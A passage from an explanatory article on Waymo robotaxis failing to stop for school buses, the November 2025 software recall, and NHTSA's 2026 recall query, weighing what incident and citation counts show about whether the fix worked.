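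The failures are hard to count. A car that drives off because its software calculated that it should does not log an error, so something else has to detect the mistake. Waymo's field monitoring detected the first event. The bus in the January incident in Austin had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arm, so they provide an independent check on the robotaxi's perception. A company that searched only its own cars' logs for buses would miss every bus that the cars had failed to recognise.

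Waymo could also have measured the correction's effect cleanly by installing it on half the cars for two weeks and comparing the two halves, but that would have left cars with a known fault driving near children. Sending it to every car was the right decision, though any before-and-after comparison now also reflects changes in the fleet, the season and the number of people looking for violations.

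### The recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy works. The agency says most of the incidents identified in its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo completed the repair. It will also look for the causes of these later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

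"A majority" sounds like proof that the repair failed, but the periods are very different in length. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete. Between then and the query there were roughly 35 weeks of school. Suppose there were ten incidents a week before the repair and three a week after it:

before: 9 × 10 = 90

after: 35 × 3 = 105

Even if the software fix prevented 70% of incidents, most of those NHTSA counted could still fall after the repair date, provided the count covered a long enough period afterward. If the count stopped in the winter, that period would be much shorter, and the same majority would be much stronger evidence against the fix. Deciding between these readings requires the dates and the total number of incidents, and the total is not public (*NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*,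 Bot Mutiny blog, 2026).

Waymo replied that it has made significant improvements around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is fairly good evidence of progress. Waymo received 12 citations for the fault in about seven weeks of autumn 2025. At that rate, it would have received about 34 in the roughly 20 school weeks from the end of March to early November, and chance can't explain a drop to none. A change in how often police write citations could explain part of the drop. Citations also undercount violations, and the first known event in September 2025 didn't lead to one.

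The reply also doesn't show that the November 2025 correction worked. The January incident happened two months after it. If the citations stopped in March, the reason may have been something else Waymo changed during the winter, such as a later release or new instructions for remote staff. Engineers need to know which change helped, because otherwise they may remove it in a later update.

According to Wilson, Waymo has argued that the recall process doesn't suit software that improves continuously. It has a point about timing, since it had corrected every car more than three weeks before it filed the school-bus recall. But one of Waymo's software updates had introduced the fault, and the cars drove with it for weeks before the company's engineers found the cause.
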